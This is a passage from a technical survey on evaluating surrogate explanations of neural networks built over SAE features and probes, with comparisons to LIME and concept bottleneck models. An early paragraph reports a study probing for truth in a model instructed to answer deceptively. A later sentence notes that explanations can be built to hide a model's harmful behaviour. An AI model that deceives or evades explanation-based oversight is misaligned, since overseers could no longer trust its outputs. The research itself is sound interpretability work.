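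Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They calculated each SAE feature's weight in the probe as $w\cdot d_j$, where $w$ is the probe's direction, and measured how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features ranked in the top 100 on both measures, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

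They then deleted features that were on both lists, which changed the model's answer on 13% of statements when they deleted 16 features and on 27% when they deleted 54. Deleting an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and deleting random features changed 1%. The contrast was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Deleting features on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random features. The features important only to the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but less than their weights suggested.

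Part of the problem was that $w\cdot d_j$ doesn't depend on how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contributions to the probe's score on actual inputs, deleting them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 with the largest weights. Features of a surrogate should likewise be chosen for testing by $\beta_jz_j$, not by $\beta_j$ alone.

### Features that predict errors and features that change answers

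A surrogate that predicts when a model will be wrong may not explain why. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, tested this on multiple-choice questions, using two small Gemma 3 models and eight datasets. Classifiers on SAE features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.715. But a feature could predict errors because it tracks uncertainty, the topic or the format of the question, without influencing the answer.

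To filter out such features, they varied the prompt's wording and the order of the answers. For each feature, they measured how much its activation depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt template, the answer order, and properties of the text such as its length. They ranked the tested features on each of these four measures and rejected any feature above the 80th percentile on at least one. This filter, along with requirements on how often and how consistently a feature was useful, cut about 81,000 candidates to 2,205. They kept the best 300, then chose 55 whose decoder directions pointed toward the correct answer or its strongest rival.

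In the interventions, they set one feature $j$ at a time to a new value $\tau$ by changing the activation at each token in part of the prompt:

$$h'=h+(\tau-z_j)\,d_j.$$

The new value was zero, the feature's average, or its current value plus one, two or four standard deviations. They measured the change in the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong answer. The table combines their results for the question and the answer options:

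| Features | Interventions | Average size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 41,280 | 0.187 | 35 | 36 |
| Random active | 28,545 | 0.146 | 8 | 13 |

The selected features moved the margin slightly more than random ones and corrected a larger share of wrong answers (0.19%, against 0.06%). But they also made about as many right answers wrong, and the direction of a feature's effect wasn't consistent across prompt formats or answer orders. At the last token of the prompt, the selected features moved the margin less than random ones. They influence the choice between answers a little, but they are not the cause of the models' errors.

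Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting false statements by language models. Its features predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random features. Changing its features at the last token moved the margin by 1.76 on average, over seven times as much as changing random features, but didn't correct significantly more answers. The HalluSAE features were active on more than half the prompts, while a typical random feature was active on about 0.1%. A feature can have a large effect on the logits because it is active on most prompts, even if it has little to do with whether a particular answer is right.

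They report that 95.5% of the HalluSAE features failed their filter. If the four measurements were independent, 59% of all features would fail by exceeding the 80th percentile on at least one of them. The HalluSAE features fail more often than that, but failing the filter is not by itself strong evidence that a feature only tracks format.

The audit suggests that how a surrogate should be tested depends on what it is used for. If it is only used to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, accuracy on new questions is enough. If it is used to explain why the model chose an answer, changing the features it uses has to shift the model's choice in the predicted direction, and by more than changing random features of similar strength and frequency would.

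### The objection that deletion creates unnatural states

Intervention tests can also mislead, because deleting a feature can put the network into a state that no real input produces, and its behavior there may be little evidence of how it normally works. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a network component and that there is no reason to assume it is neutral.

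In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions, and even unedited SAE reconstructions, move real networks' activations away from their natural distribution. Combining parts of two natural activations can easily do this. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and so outside the circle.

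Moving an activation away from its natural values does no harm if the later layers ignore the direction of the change. It is misleading if it activates a pathway the network never uses on real inputs, especially if this produces the answer the researcher expected. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with an extra training objective that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, but this shrinks harmless differences as well as harmful ones.

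One response is to replace the feature's value with something better than zero. Mean ablation uses the feature's average, and resample ablation uses its value on another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers these methods because they keep the network closer to its usual activations and remove only information that varies across the dataset. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes using a constant chosen to reduce the network's performance as little as possible.

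Replacing a feature with its average works especially well for testing a surrogate. Suppose a feature for English text has a value near 5 on every input. It explains none of the differences between inputs, so its effect belongs in the surrogate's constant. Setting it to zero might still severely disrupt the output, whereas replacing it with its average would correctly show almost no effect. The surrogate's predicted change must use the same replacement, so for a weighted sum it is $\beta_j(\bar z_j-z_j)$, where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average.

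For most SAE features, though, zero is already the usual value, so deleting one is less drastic than deleting a whole layer or attention head. The resulting combination of features may still be unnatural, such as no active feature for sport but twenty active features for football teams. Researchers can at least check how much a deletion disturbs the network. In the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, deleting the features shared by the probe and the model removed 5.7% of the activation's length on average, and the model still always answered "True" or "False". This rules out general breakdown, but even a small change could activate an unusual pathway.

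In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether such cases can be detected. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved normally, but some interventions activated them. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which successful interventions had depended on them. One task was to change the next word from "he" to "she", or the reverse, after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

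Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect misleading successes. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified them with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A better method forced each neuron after the intervention back into the range it has on real inputs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This reached an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some of these cases but not all.

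In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one demanding test. For that test, Liu and Chen trained an intervention to switch a verb between singular and plural while barring it from the most important directions in the activations. Trained interventions are especially prone to this problem because training rewards any change that produces the desired answer. Deleting a feature chosen in advance is probably safer because it doesn't involve searching for a change that works. However, a builder who tries many features and strengths and reports only those that confirm the surrogate is also doing such a search.

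One can also change the input instead of the activations, as Dugan and colleagues did by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property. The network then processes a real text, so its internal state is much more likely to be natural. But it is hard to remove one feature from a text without changing others. For example, a rewrite that removes an agency mark may also change the article's length or tone.

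## Comparison with LIME and other local surrogates

LIME is the best-known method for explaining a single prediction. It queries a network on many altered copies of one input, such as an article with some words deleted, and fits a small linear model to the outputs. Because it doesn't use activations, it can explain any classifier that someone can query. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and many later methods use the same approach.

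### How LIME works

LIME starts by dividing the input $x$ into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then takes four steps:

1. It makes random samples by switching parts off, which means deleting words or graying out patches. A list $z'$ of ones and zeros records which parts the sample $z$ keeps.
2. It runs the network on each sample and records the output $f(z)$, usually the probability of one class.
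3. It gives each sample a weight that depends on how close the sample is to $x$.
4. It fits a linear model $g(z')$ with only a few nonzero weights, which serve as the explanation.

In symbols, the explanation is

$$\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $G$ is the family of allowed surrogates, and the sum measures a surrogate's mismatch with the network. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ falls as the distance $D$ from $x$ grows, and the width $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. The term $\Omega(g)$ limits complexity by being zero for a model with at most $K$ nonzero weights and infinite for any other. An exact solution would take too long, so LIME picks $K$ parts with a lasso and then refits their weights without a penalty.

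For example, take the network that gives an article a Sport score of 4 if it has sports vocabulary and no agency mark, and 0 otherwise. To explain its score of 0 for an article with both, treat the vocabulary and the mark as two parts. With $\sigma = 0.95$, the four possible samples are:

| Sports vocabulary | Agency mark | Network's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0 | 1 |
| kept | removed | 4 | 1/3 |
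| removed | kept | 0 | 1/3 |
| removed | removed | 0 | 1/9 |

The best fit is $2.25 + A - 3B$, where $A$ stands for the vocabulary and $B$ for the mark. If $\sigma$ is very large, all four samples count equally and the weights become 2 and −2, as in the weighted sum for all articles. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the weights approach 0 and −4. These are the correct effects for this article, since removing the mark raises its score by 4 and removing the vocabulary changes nothing. A local surrogate can therefore be right about one article even when a single weighted sum for all articles is misleading.

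But LIME can only switch off parts that are present. If an article has sports vocabulary and no mark, LIME's explanation can't include the mark, although adding one would lower the score to 0.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME's usefulness on a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

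### Unrealistic samples and unstable results

A text with random words missing, or a photograph with gray patches, is unlike most inputs a network receives in use, so the network's outputs may be poor evidence of how it handles real inputs. Deleting a feature inside a network can cause a similar problem by putting the network in an unnatural state.

The problem is easier to measure in tabular data. Burger looked at two measurements in a breast-cancer dataset, mean radius and mean perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated. When random changes ignored the correlation, a test that flags about a tenth of real cases as unusual flagged 66% of the samples. Preserving the correlation cut this to 12%. But it didn't prevent impossible values in census data, where about 73% of samples broke a physical constraint under either method. This was mostly because capital gains and losses are zero for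 many people, and random noise often makes one of them negative.

LIME's results also vary between runs because its samples are random. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that when the model being explained is linear, the surrogate's weights converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. More samples therefore reduce this variation, but each one requires another query to the network.

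In *ABLE*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025) identify another problem with random sampling. If an input lies far from the network's decision boundary, nearly all the samples around it get the same answer, so they provide little information about what would change that answer. ABLE pushes each nearby sample just across the boundary and then just back again, and fits a linear model to the resulting pairs. In tests on 18 networks for tabular data, it had the highest fidelity in 16 cases and the best stability in 12. The tests included four versions of ABLE, which gave it more chances to come first than a single version would have had.

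Local methods like LIME use only a network's outputs on altered inputs, so a developer can build a model whose harmful behavior doesn't show up in the explanations.

### The width of the neighborhood

LIME's formula does not specify the width $\sigma$, and the choice can change the explanation completely. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) explained a classifier's prediction for one wine at several widths. At a width of 0.1, every weight was zero. Increasing the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the most important features.

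The zeros arise because practically all the sample weight lies on the unaltered input. At a width of 0.1, a sample at distance 1 has a weight of only $e^{-100}$. A constant fits the unaltered input perfectly, so even a tiny penalty sets the surrogate's other coefficients to zero. This is surprising, since a smaller neighborhood should be easier to approximate.

Gaudel and colleagues therefore draw samples from a narrower range and weight them equally. An image patch can be slightly darker, for instance, instead of just present or gray. As the range shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each part of the input. This method doesn't work for text, because a word can't be slightly present. It also gives weights of zero for decision trees, because their output is flat between thresholds.

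Garreau and von Luxburg found a worse problem in the version of LIME for tables. This version divides the range of each variable into four bins with equal shares of the data, and a sample "keeps" a variable if its value stays in the same bin as the original. For a linear model with slope $a_j$ on variable $j$, their formula for the LIME weight amounts to

$$\beta_j = a_j\big(\bar x_j^{\,\text{same bin}}-\bar x_j^{\,\text{other bins}}\big),$$

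where the two averages are over samples weighted by closeness. If the averages are equal, the weight is zero however large $a_j$ is.

Suppose a variable is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the input's value is 0.43, in the bin from 0 to 0.67. In their version of the weighting, a width of 0.53 centers the weighted samples on 0.34, the middle of the bin. The samples in other bins then lie evenly on both sides, so they have the same average as the samples inside the bin, and the variable disappears from the explanation.

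Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with the model $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight irrelevant variables. At a width of 1, LIME gave the two relevant variables weights of about 11.4 and −4.1, although their effects are equally large. At a width of 0.53, the second weight was zero but the first was not. More samples can't help, because the weights converge to these values. The analysis covers only linear models without a penalty, but they expect more complicated models to fare worse.

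### Target-model skill

These faults make it important to check how well each local surrogate matches the network, and on which inputs. Burger's target-model skill compares the surrogate $g$ with a simpler reference predictor $r$:

$$\mathrm{TMS}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\big[(g(x)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb E\big[(r(x)-f(x))^2\big]}.$$

Both averages cover the same stated range of inputs. The score works like $R^2$, except that 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference. If the reference is the network's average output on those inputs, the score equals $R^2$.

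Burger first tested local surrogates on a small network that separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. For 50 points near the decision boundary, Burger fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on random points nearby and compared it with a constant prediction:

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
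| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates had an overall skill of 0.74, but their match was much weaker close to the point being explained. Few test points lie there, so they have little effect on the overall score. At the point itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. These surrogates didn't use LIME's closeness weights, which are meant to prevent this problem, and points near a boundary are probably the hardest to explain. The result shows how misleading an average can be, but it doesn't establish how often LIME has this problem.

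The next experiment did use LIME's fitting procedure. Burger explained 250 predictions of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, over ten random splits of the census data. For each prediction, Burger drew the 1,500 samples in several ways and tested the surrogates on the 50 most similar held-out records:

| Samples | Squared error | Error at the explained case | Most important feature changed | Unusual samples |
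|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | baseline | 4% |
| A new draw of the same kind | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8% | 4% |
| The same records with columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20% | 5% |
| LIME's own sampling | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90% | 36% |

Repeating the draw alone changed the most important feature in 8% of cases. Shuffling the columns, which breaks the links between features, changed it in 20% of cases but barely affected how closely the surrogate matched the forest. The error on nearby records is therefore not enough to determine which explanation is right.

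LIME's own sampling gave a much larger error, but unrealistic samples may not be the only reason. The sampling also draws from a wider range of values, while the test records resembled the real records used in the other rows. Burger gives no skill scores for this experiment, so the results don't show whether LIME did better than a simple reference.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users how well each explanation fits the samples. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) similarly takes each image's fit into account when interpreting LIME's weights for image networks. Burger's results suggest also checking the fit on real inputs close to the one being explained.

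### LIME over concepts

Some of LIME's faults come from how it divides an input into parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No list of image patches can explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture.

In *Beyond Attribution*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2024) replace LIME's words and patches with concepts, such as the objects in an image or the topics of a text. Their framework, UnCLE, keeps LIME's fitting step but uses one pretrained model to find the concepts and another to produce realistic versions of the input without some of them. For example, an image generator can remove a child from a photograph and fill in the background. In tests, 96.8% of the altered inputs had the requested concepts.

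UnCLE was compared with ordinary LIME by removing the parts of the image that each explanation ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of the network's original answer fell. The average drop was 0.164 larger for UnCLE's concepts than for LIME's patches. Some of this difference may arise because removing a whole object can change more of an image than removing a patch.

Another test measured how well explanations predict whether an image classifier will keep its answer when concepts change. ConceptLIME, an earlier concept-based version of LIME, was right 78% of the time on average across nine combinations of network and dataset. Kernel SHAP, a close relative of LIME that weights samples differently, reached 87% with UnCLE's concepts.

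These concepts come from outside models rather than the target network's activations, so they can show that removing the child changes the answer, but not whether the network has a feature for children.

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from the input to the concepts. It alters regions of a retinal image and fits a surrogate to the changes in concept scores, such as those for blood vessels. For one source of concepts, the surrogate's $R^2$ was 0.85. The same approach could help explain how the input produces the features used by a surrogate over learned features, which is usually opaque. However, the surrogate in *ConceptSMILE* is a large collection of decision trees, so a person can't simply read it.

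*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly fifty variants of LIME, none of which explains predictions in terms of SAE features or probe scores. There appears to be no later method that does so, and no direct comparison of fidelity between LIME and a surrogate over such features. The SHAP experiments of Xie and Al-Moubayed come closest, but they explain a sentiment classifier trained on human labels rather than a surrogate for the network's outputs.

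In principle, running LIME over SAE features is simple. The parts are the features active on the input, and switching them off changes the activation to

$$h' = h-\sum_{j\,\text{active}}(1-z'_j)\,z_j d_j,$$

where $z'_j$ is 1 if the sample keeps feature $j$ and 0 if not. The later layers then compute the output from $h'$. If all that remains is a linear last step $w\cdot h+b$, the output is exactly linear in the $z'_j$, and the weight of feature $j$ is $(w\cdot d_j)z_j$. Any width and any sufficiently varied set of samples gives the same weights if there is no penalty, so the sampling adds nothing to the direct calculation. At earlier layers, the output is no longer linear in the features, and both the width and the samples matter again.

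### What internal features change

The two approaches differ as follows:

| | LIME | Surrogate over learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Outputs for chosen inputs | Activations and outputs |
| Units | Words, image patches or table columns | Probe scores or SAE features |
| Reach | One input | Usually all inputs of the kind used for fitting |
| Main sources of instability | Random samples and width | Correlated features and the SAE's training |
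| Cost | Many queries for each explanation | Training probes or an SAE, then one run per input |
| Unrealistic inputs | Used in every fit | Used only in intervention tests |

A surrogate fitted to real inputs doesn't depend on unrealistic samples or an arbitrary kernel width, as LIME does. It also gives the same explanation every time for the same input. Internal features can also describe properties of the whole input, so a probe for sepia tones could explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned images "retro".

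Real inputs, however, can't separate features that always occur together, like the agency mark and the city name. LIME can separate them because it queries the network on unrealistic samples, such as copies with the mark but without the city name. A surrogate over learned features needs separate interventions to get the same information.

Correlated features and overly simple readouts cause problems for both approaches. In both, an average score can also hide errors near the case being explained. This may be worse for a surrogate that covers all inputs, since its fit isn't focused on any one of them. A builder can check for such errors by computing target-model skill on the real inputs whose features are most similar to the case's. If the score is low, they can refit the readout with more weight on those inputs. As with LIME, they must then choose how wide a neighborhood to weight, but they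 avoid LIME's unrealistic samples because the inputs are real.

Xie and Al-Moubayed's results give some support to such local explanations. They compared SHAP values with the direction and size of the change when they deleted active SAE features. For their linear classifier, a review's own SHAP values matched these changes poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.14, but still better than values averaged over many reviews, which had a correlation of −0.31.

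They also found that missing evidence is hard to explain. When they added a clause with clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP values identified the features whose activations changed, with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance.

Which method takes less compute depends on how many predictions need explaining. In 2016, LIME took about 10 minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network and under 3 seconds for a random forest with 5,000 samples. Hardware is faster now, but each new explanation still needs its own queries. Training an SAE takes far more compute up front, but each explanation then takes a single run of the network. If a public SAE fits the target network well, little compute is needed up front.

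The choice between LIME and a surrogate over SAE features often depends on access to the model's internals. An outside auditor who can only query a company's model can use LIME but can't compute SAE features. Someone who can use both methods could compare them fairly easily by testing how well each surrogate predicts the change in the network's output when a realistic rewrite removes one property from a text. The baseline would be to predict no change.

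## Comparison with concept bottleneck models

A surrogate describes a network that stays in use, whereas a concept bottleneck model replaces the network and computes its answers from named concepts alone. An auditor who finds that a bottleneck model gives weight to an unwanted concept can therefore change its decisions by deleting that weight, while deleting the same weight from a surrogate leaves the network unchanged.

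In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and penalized differences between each neuron's output and its concept's label during training. The later layers received only these neurons' outputs. One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints. Another identified the same 200 bird species as in the CME experiments, using the same 112 concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can correct that value and the model will recompute the grade.

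On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as a standard network. On the birds, the standard network misidentified the species 17.5% of the time. A bottleneck model whose final classifier was trained on the true concept values had an error rate of 24.0%. Training both halves together, which lets the concept scores shift in ways that help identify the species, reduced this to 19.9%.

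Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the standard bird network. The probes got 9.3% of concept values wrong, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. A surrogate has to work with whatever the target network represents, while a bottleneck model is trained to represent the chosen concepts.

### Post-hoc bottlenecks

A standard concept bottleneck model requires training a new network on data with concept labels. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead freeze a trained network and train a probe for each concept on 50 pairs of images, which can come from another dataset. A sparse linear classifier then predicts the true label from the probes' scores.

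This is very close to a surrogate over probe scores, with the same feature map and the same form of readout. But the readout learns from the true labels, so the result is a new classifier that shares the old network's early layers. Like the one-split tree for the news articles, it can be right where the network is wrong, and then it can't explain the network's mistake.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on the concepts. For classifying skin lesions as malignant or benign, the AUC was 0.947 with eight concepts, compared with 0.963 for the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 52.0% with 170 concepts, compared with 70.1% for the original network.

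To close such gaps, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a second classifier that receives the full activation and corrects the first. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.0%, but *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that bypassing the concepts in this way weakens the bottleneck. The correction must have changed the answer on at least 16% of the images, and the concepts don't explain those changes.

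### Training on the network's outputs

Replacing the true labels with the network's outputs turns a post-hoc bottleneck into a surrogate. A poor score then means that the concepts and readout fail to reproduce this network, though they may still suffice for the task. Adding a second classifier over the full activation would defeat the purpose, since the network's last layers already compute its outputs exactly from that activation.

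*SurroCBM* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early example of training a concept model this way. The method explains several classifiers of the same images at once. It compresses each image into a few concept values, and a decoder must be able to rebuild the image from them. For each classifier, a mask selects the relevant concepts and a small decision tree predicts the classifier's output from them. Training penalizes mismatches with the classifiers' outputs, overlap between concepts, the number of concepts used and the size of the trees.

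They tested it on images of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5, using six concepts. To find out what a concept meant, they varied its value and looked at how the decoded image changed.

| Classifier's task | Concepts used | Tree nodes | Match | Match after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Odd or even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Are the last two digits the same? | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
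| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

Pan and colleagues call these scores "accuracy" but present them as measures of how well the surrogate mimics each classifier. The extra training used images that the decoder generated by fixing the relevant concepts and randomly varying the others. This training helped most on the hardest task, much as TREPAN's generated examples helped where its tree had too little data.

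SurroCBM learns its concepts from the images without using the classifiers' activations. Its concept for the third digit shows that a classifier's answers can be computed from that digit, but not that the classifier represents it. A surrogate over learned features has the same training target as SurroCBM but uses frozen activations, as a post-hoc bottleneck does.

### Random concepts can score well

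Features taken from the activations can still have meaningless names. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones and trained only the final classifier. As they added more random directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc bottlenecks with real concepts did only slightly better than those with the same number of random directions.

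Their explanation is that the classifier can recover the original activation from the random scores. Suppose that the activations all lie in a subspace with $r$ dimensions, so that $h=Us$ for a fixed matrix $U$ and a short vector $s$. A random matrix $P$ turns each activation into $K$ scores, $z=Ph=PUs$. If $K$ is at least $r$, the columns of $PU$ are almost certainly independent, so its pseudoinverse $(PU)^{+}$ recovers $s$. If the network's last layer computes its logits as $Wh$, then

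$$Wh = W\,U\,(PU)^{+}z,$$

which is just a weighted sum of the random scores.

The two-activation layer from the worked example shows how easily this happens. Its logit is $2h_1-h_2$. The arbitrary directions (1, 1) and (1, −2) give the scores $z_1=h_1+h_2$ and $z_2=h_1-2h_2$, and

$$z_1+z_2=2h_1-h_2.$$

If someone had labeled these directions "stripes" and "hooves", the surrogate would be "stripes plus hooves", and it would match the network perfectly even though the labels were meaningless.

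Schmalwasser and colleagues made this argument about accuracy, but it applies even more directly to fidelity, because the construction reproduces the network's outputs, including its mistakes.

Real activations probably lie near a curved surface rather than in a flat subspace. A theorem about random projections shows that, for curved surfaces also, the number of random directions needed to preserve distances grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. A flexible enough readout could then recover the activation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that readout.

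A readout with few nonzero weights makes it fairly hard for random directions to fit a logit well. If the activations vary equally in all 512 dimensions of a layer, a weighted sum of 15 random directions can account for only about 3% of a logit's variance on average. That figure would be higher if the 15 were the best of a large set, or if the activations varied in few dimensions. A builder should therefore fit a second surrogate with the same number of random directions from the same layer, under the same limit on nonzero weights. Unlike the randomized-network controls, this keeps the trained network and tests only whether the named directions matter.

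### Two ways to get the wrong concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a bottleneck "faithful" if its concept scores match the true concepts on the task's own images. This definition covers whether the features are named correctly, but not whether a surrogate makes its decisions for the same reasons as the network. They identify two ways the scores go wrong.

One is that the images used to train the probes look unlike the task's images. A probe for stripes trained on fabric may fail on birds. A bound from learning theory says that the probe's error on the task is at most its error on the concept images, plus half of a divergence $d$ between the two sets, plus terms that they treat as constant or negligible. To estimate $d$, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations and compute

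$$d\approx 2(1-2\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is that classifier's error rate. If it can only guess, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, $d$ is 1.8.

In that second case the bound adds 0.9 to an error that can't exceed 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. The divergence is more useful for comparing datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 in pairwise comparisons of four synthetic datasets and above 0.85 in a test with bird photographs. Computing the divergence also requires no concept labels for the task's images.

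The other cause arises when a vision-language model, which relates images to text, labels the concepts in the task's images. If $\tilde c$ is its label and $c^*$ the true one, training on $\tilde c$ gives the right probe when

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c-c^*)\,h\big]=0,$$

that is, when the labeling errors are unrelated to the activations. Unsystematic mistakes tend to average out. A labeler that reports a boat whenever it sees water teaches the probe to detect water. The study therefore measures the average size of the label errors and their correlation with each activation. Both measurements need true labels, so a builder would have to label a sample by hand.

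They tested both causes on generated images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. The frozen network had learned from images with several objects. For each bottleneck, they compared the usual trained classifier with a fixed one that applies the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes:

| How the probes were trained | Concept accuracy | Trained classifier | Fixed classifier |
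|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
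| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the fixed classifier barely beat the 3% expected from guessing. The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not reveal this failure.

Concept accuracy also does not reliably show when a fixed classifier will fail. It was 70% when the classifier was nearly perfect and 85% when the classifier was useless. In the 70% case, the probes' directions were almost identical to the correct ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so probably only their cutoffs were wrong. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts in these simple drawings. A probe that nearly always outputs "absent" is correct for most images, but identifying the class requires getting the shape, color and texture all right.

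Grounding DINO's errors had the weakest average correlation with the activations (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer it by this criterion. The fixed classifier ranks the three in the opposite order. The differences in correlation are small and the bottlenecks were not all trained in the same way, but the correlation still looks like a poor basis for choosing a labeler.

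### Leakage

A concept score leaks when it carries information about the answer beyond the concept itself. Suppose that two of four equally common bird species have yellow bellies. Knowing whether a bird has a yellow belly narrows four species to two, which provides one of the two bits needed to identify the species. But a probe's score for "yellow belly" is a continuous number. If it is typically 0.9 and 0.7 for the two yellow-bellied species, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two, it can distinguish all four.

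Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure this as

$$\mathrm{CTL}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(c,y)-I(c^*,y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $I(c,y)$ is the information that the score gives about the answer, $I(c^*,y)$ is the information from the true concept, and $H(y)$ is the total needed. In the example, the leakage is $(2-1)/2=0.5$. They found that continuous scores leak more than yes-or-no ones, but that models restricted to yes-or-no concepts are often less accurate and harder to train.

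A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and the one with the least leakage (0.002) predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052.

Leakage can occur even when every concept is correct. In the experiment with generated images, the probes trained on true labels made no concept errors, but the trained classifier still used leaked information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for leakage. One retrains the model on shuffled concept labels, which carry no information about the image, and checks whether it can still predict the answer. The other replaces the model's concept scores with the true concepts. This should raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, so a drop means the classifier relied on other information in the scores.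 For the same reason, correcting a concept by hand can make a leaky model worse, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes.

Surrogates over learned features have the same problem, because their readouts use continuous scores from the same kind of activations. The formula still applies if $y$ stands for the network's output. Here the surrogate can legitimately use the extra information, since the target network isn't restricted to the named concepts and may well use the difference between a score of 0.9 and one of 0.7. But the explanation in words omits that difference, so a reader who knows only that the bird has a yellow belly can't predict the network's output.

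A builder can measure how much of the surrogate's fidelity depends on information that the concept names leave out. People first mark each concept as present or absent on a sample of inputs. The builder then replaces each concept's score with its average over the inputs that have the same mark, and measures how much fidelity drops.

### Bottlenecks built from SAE features

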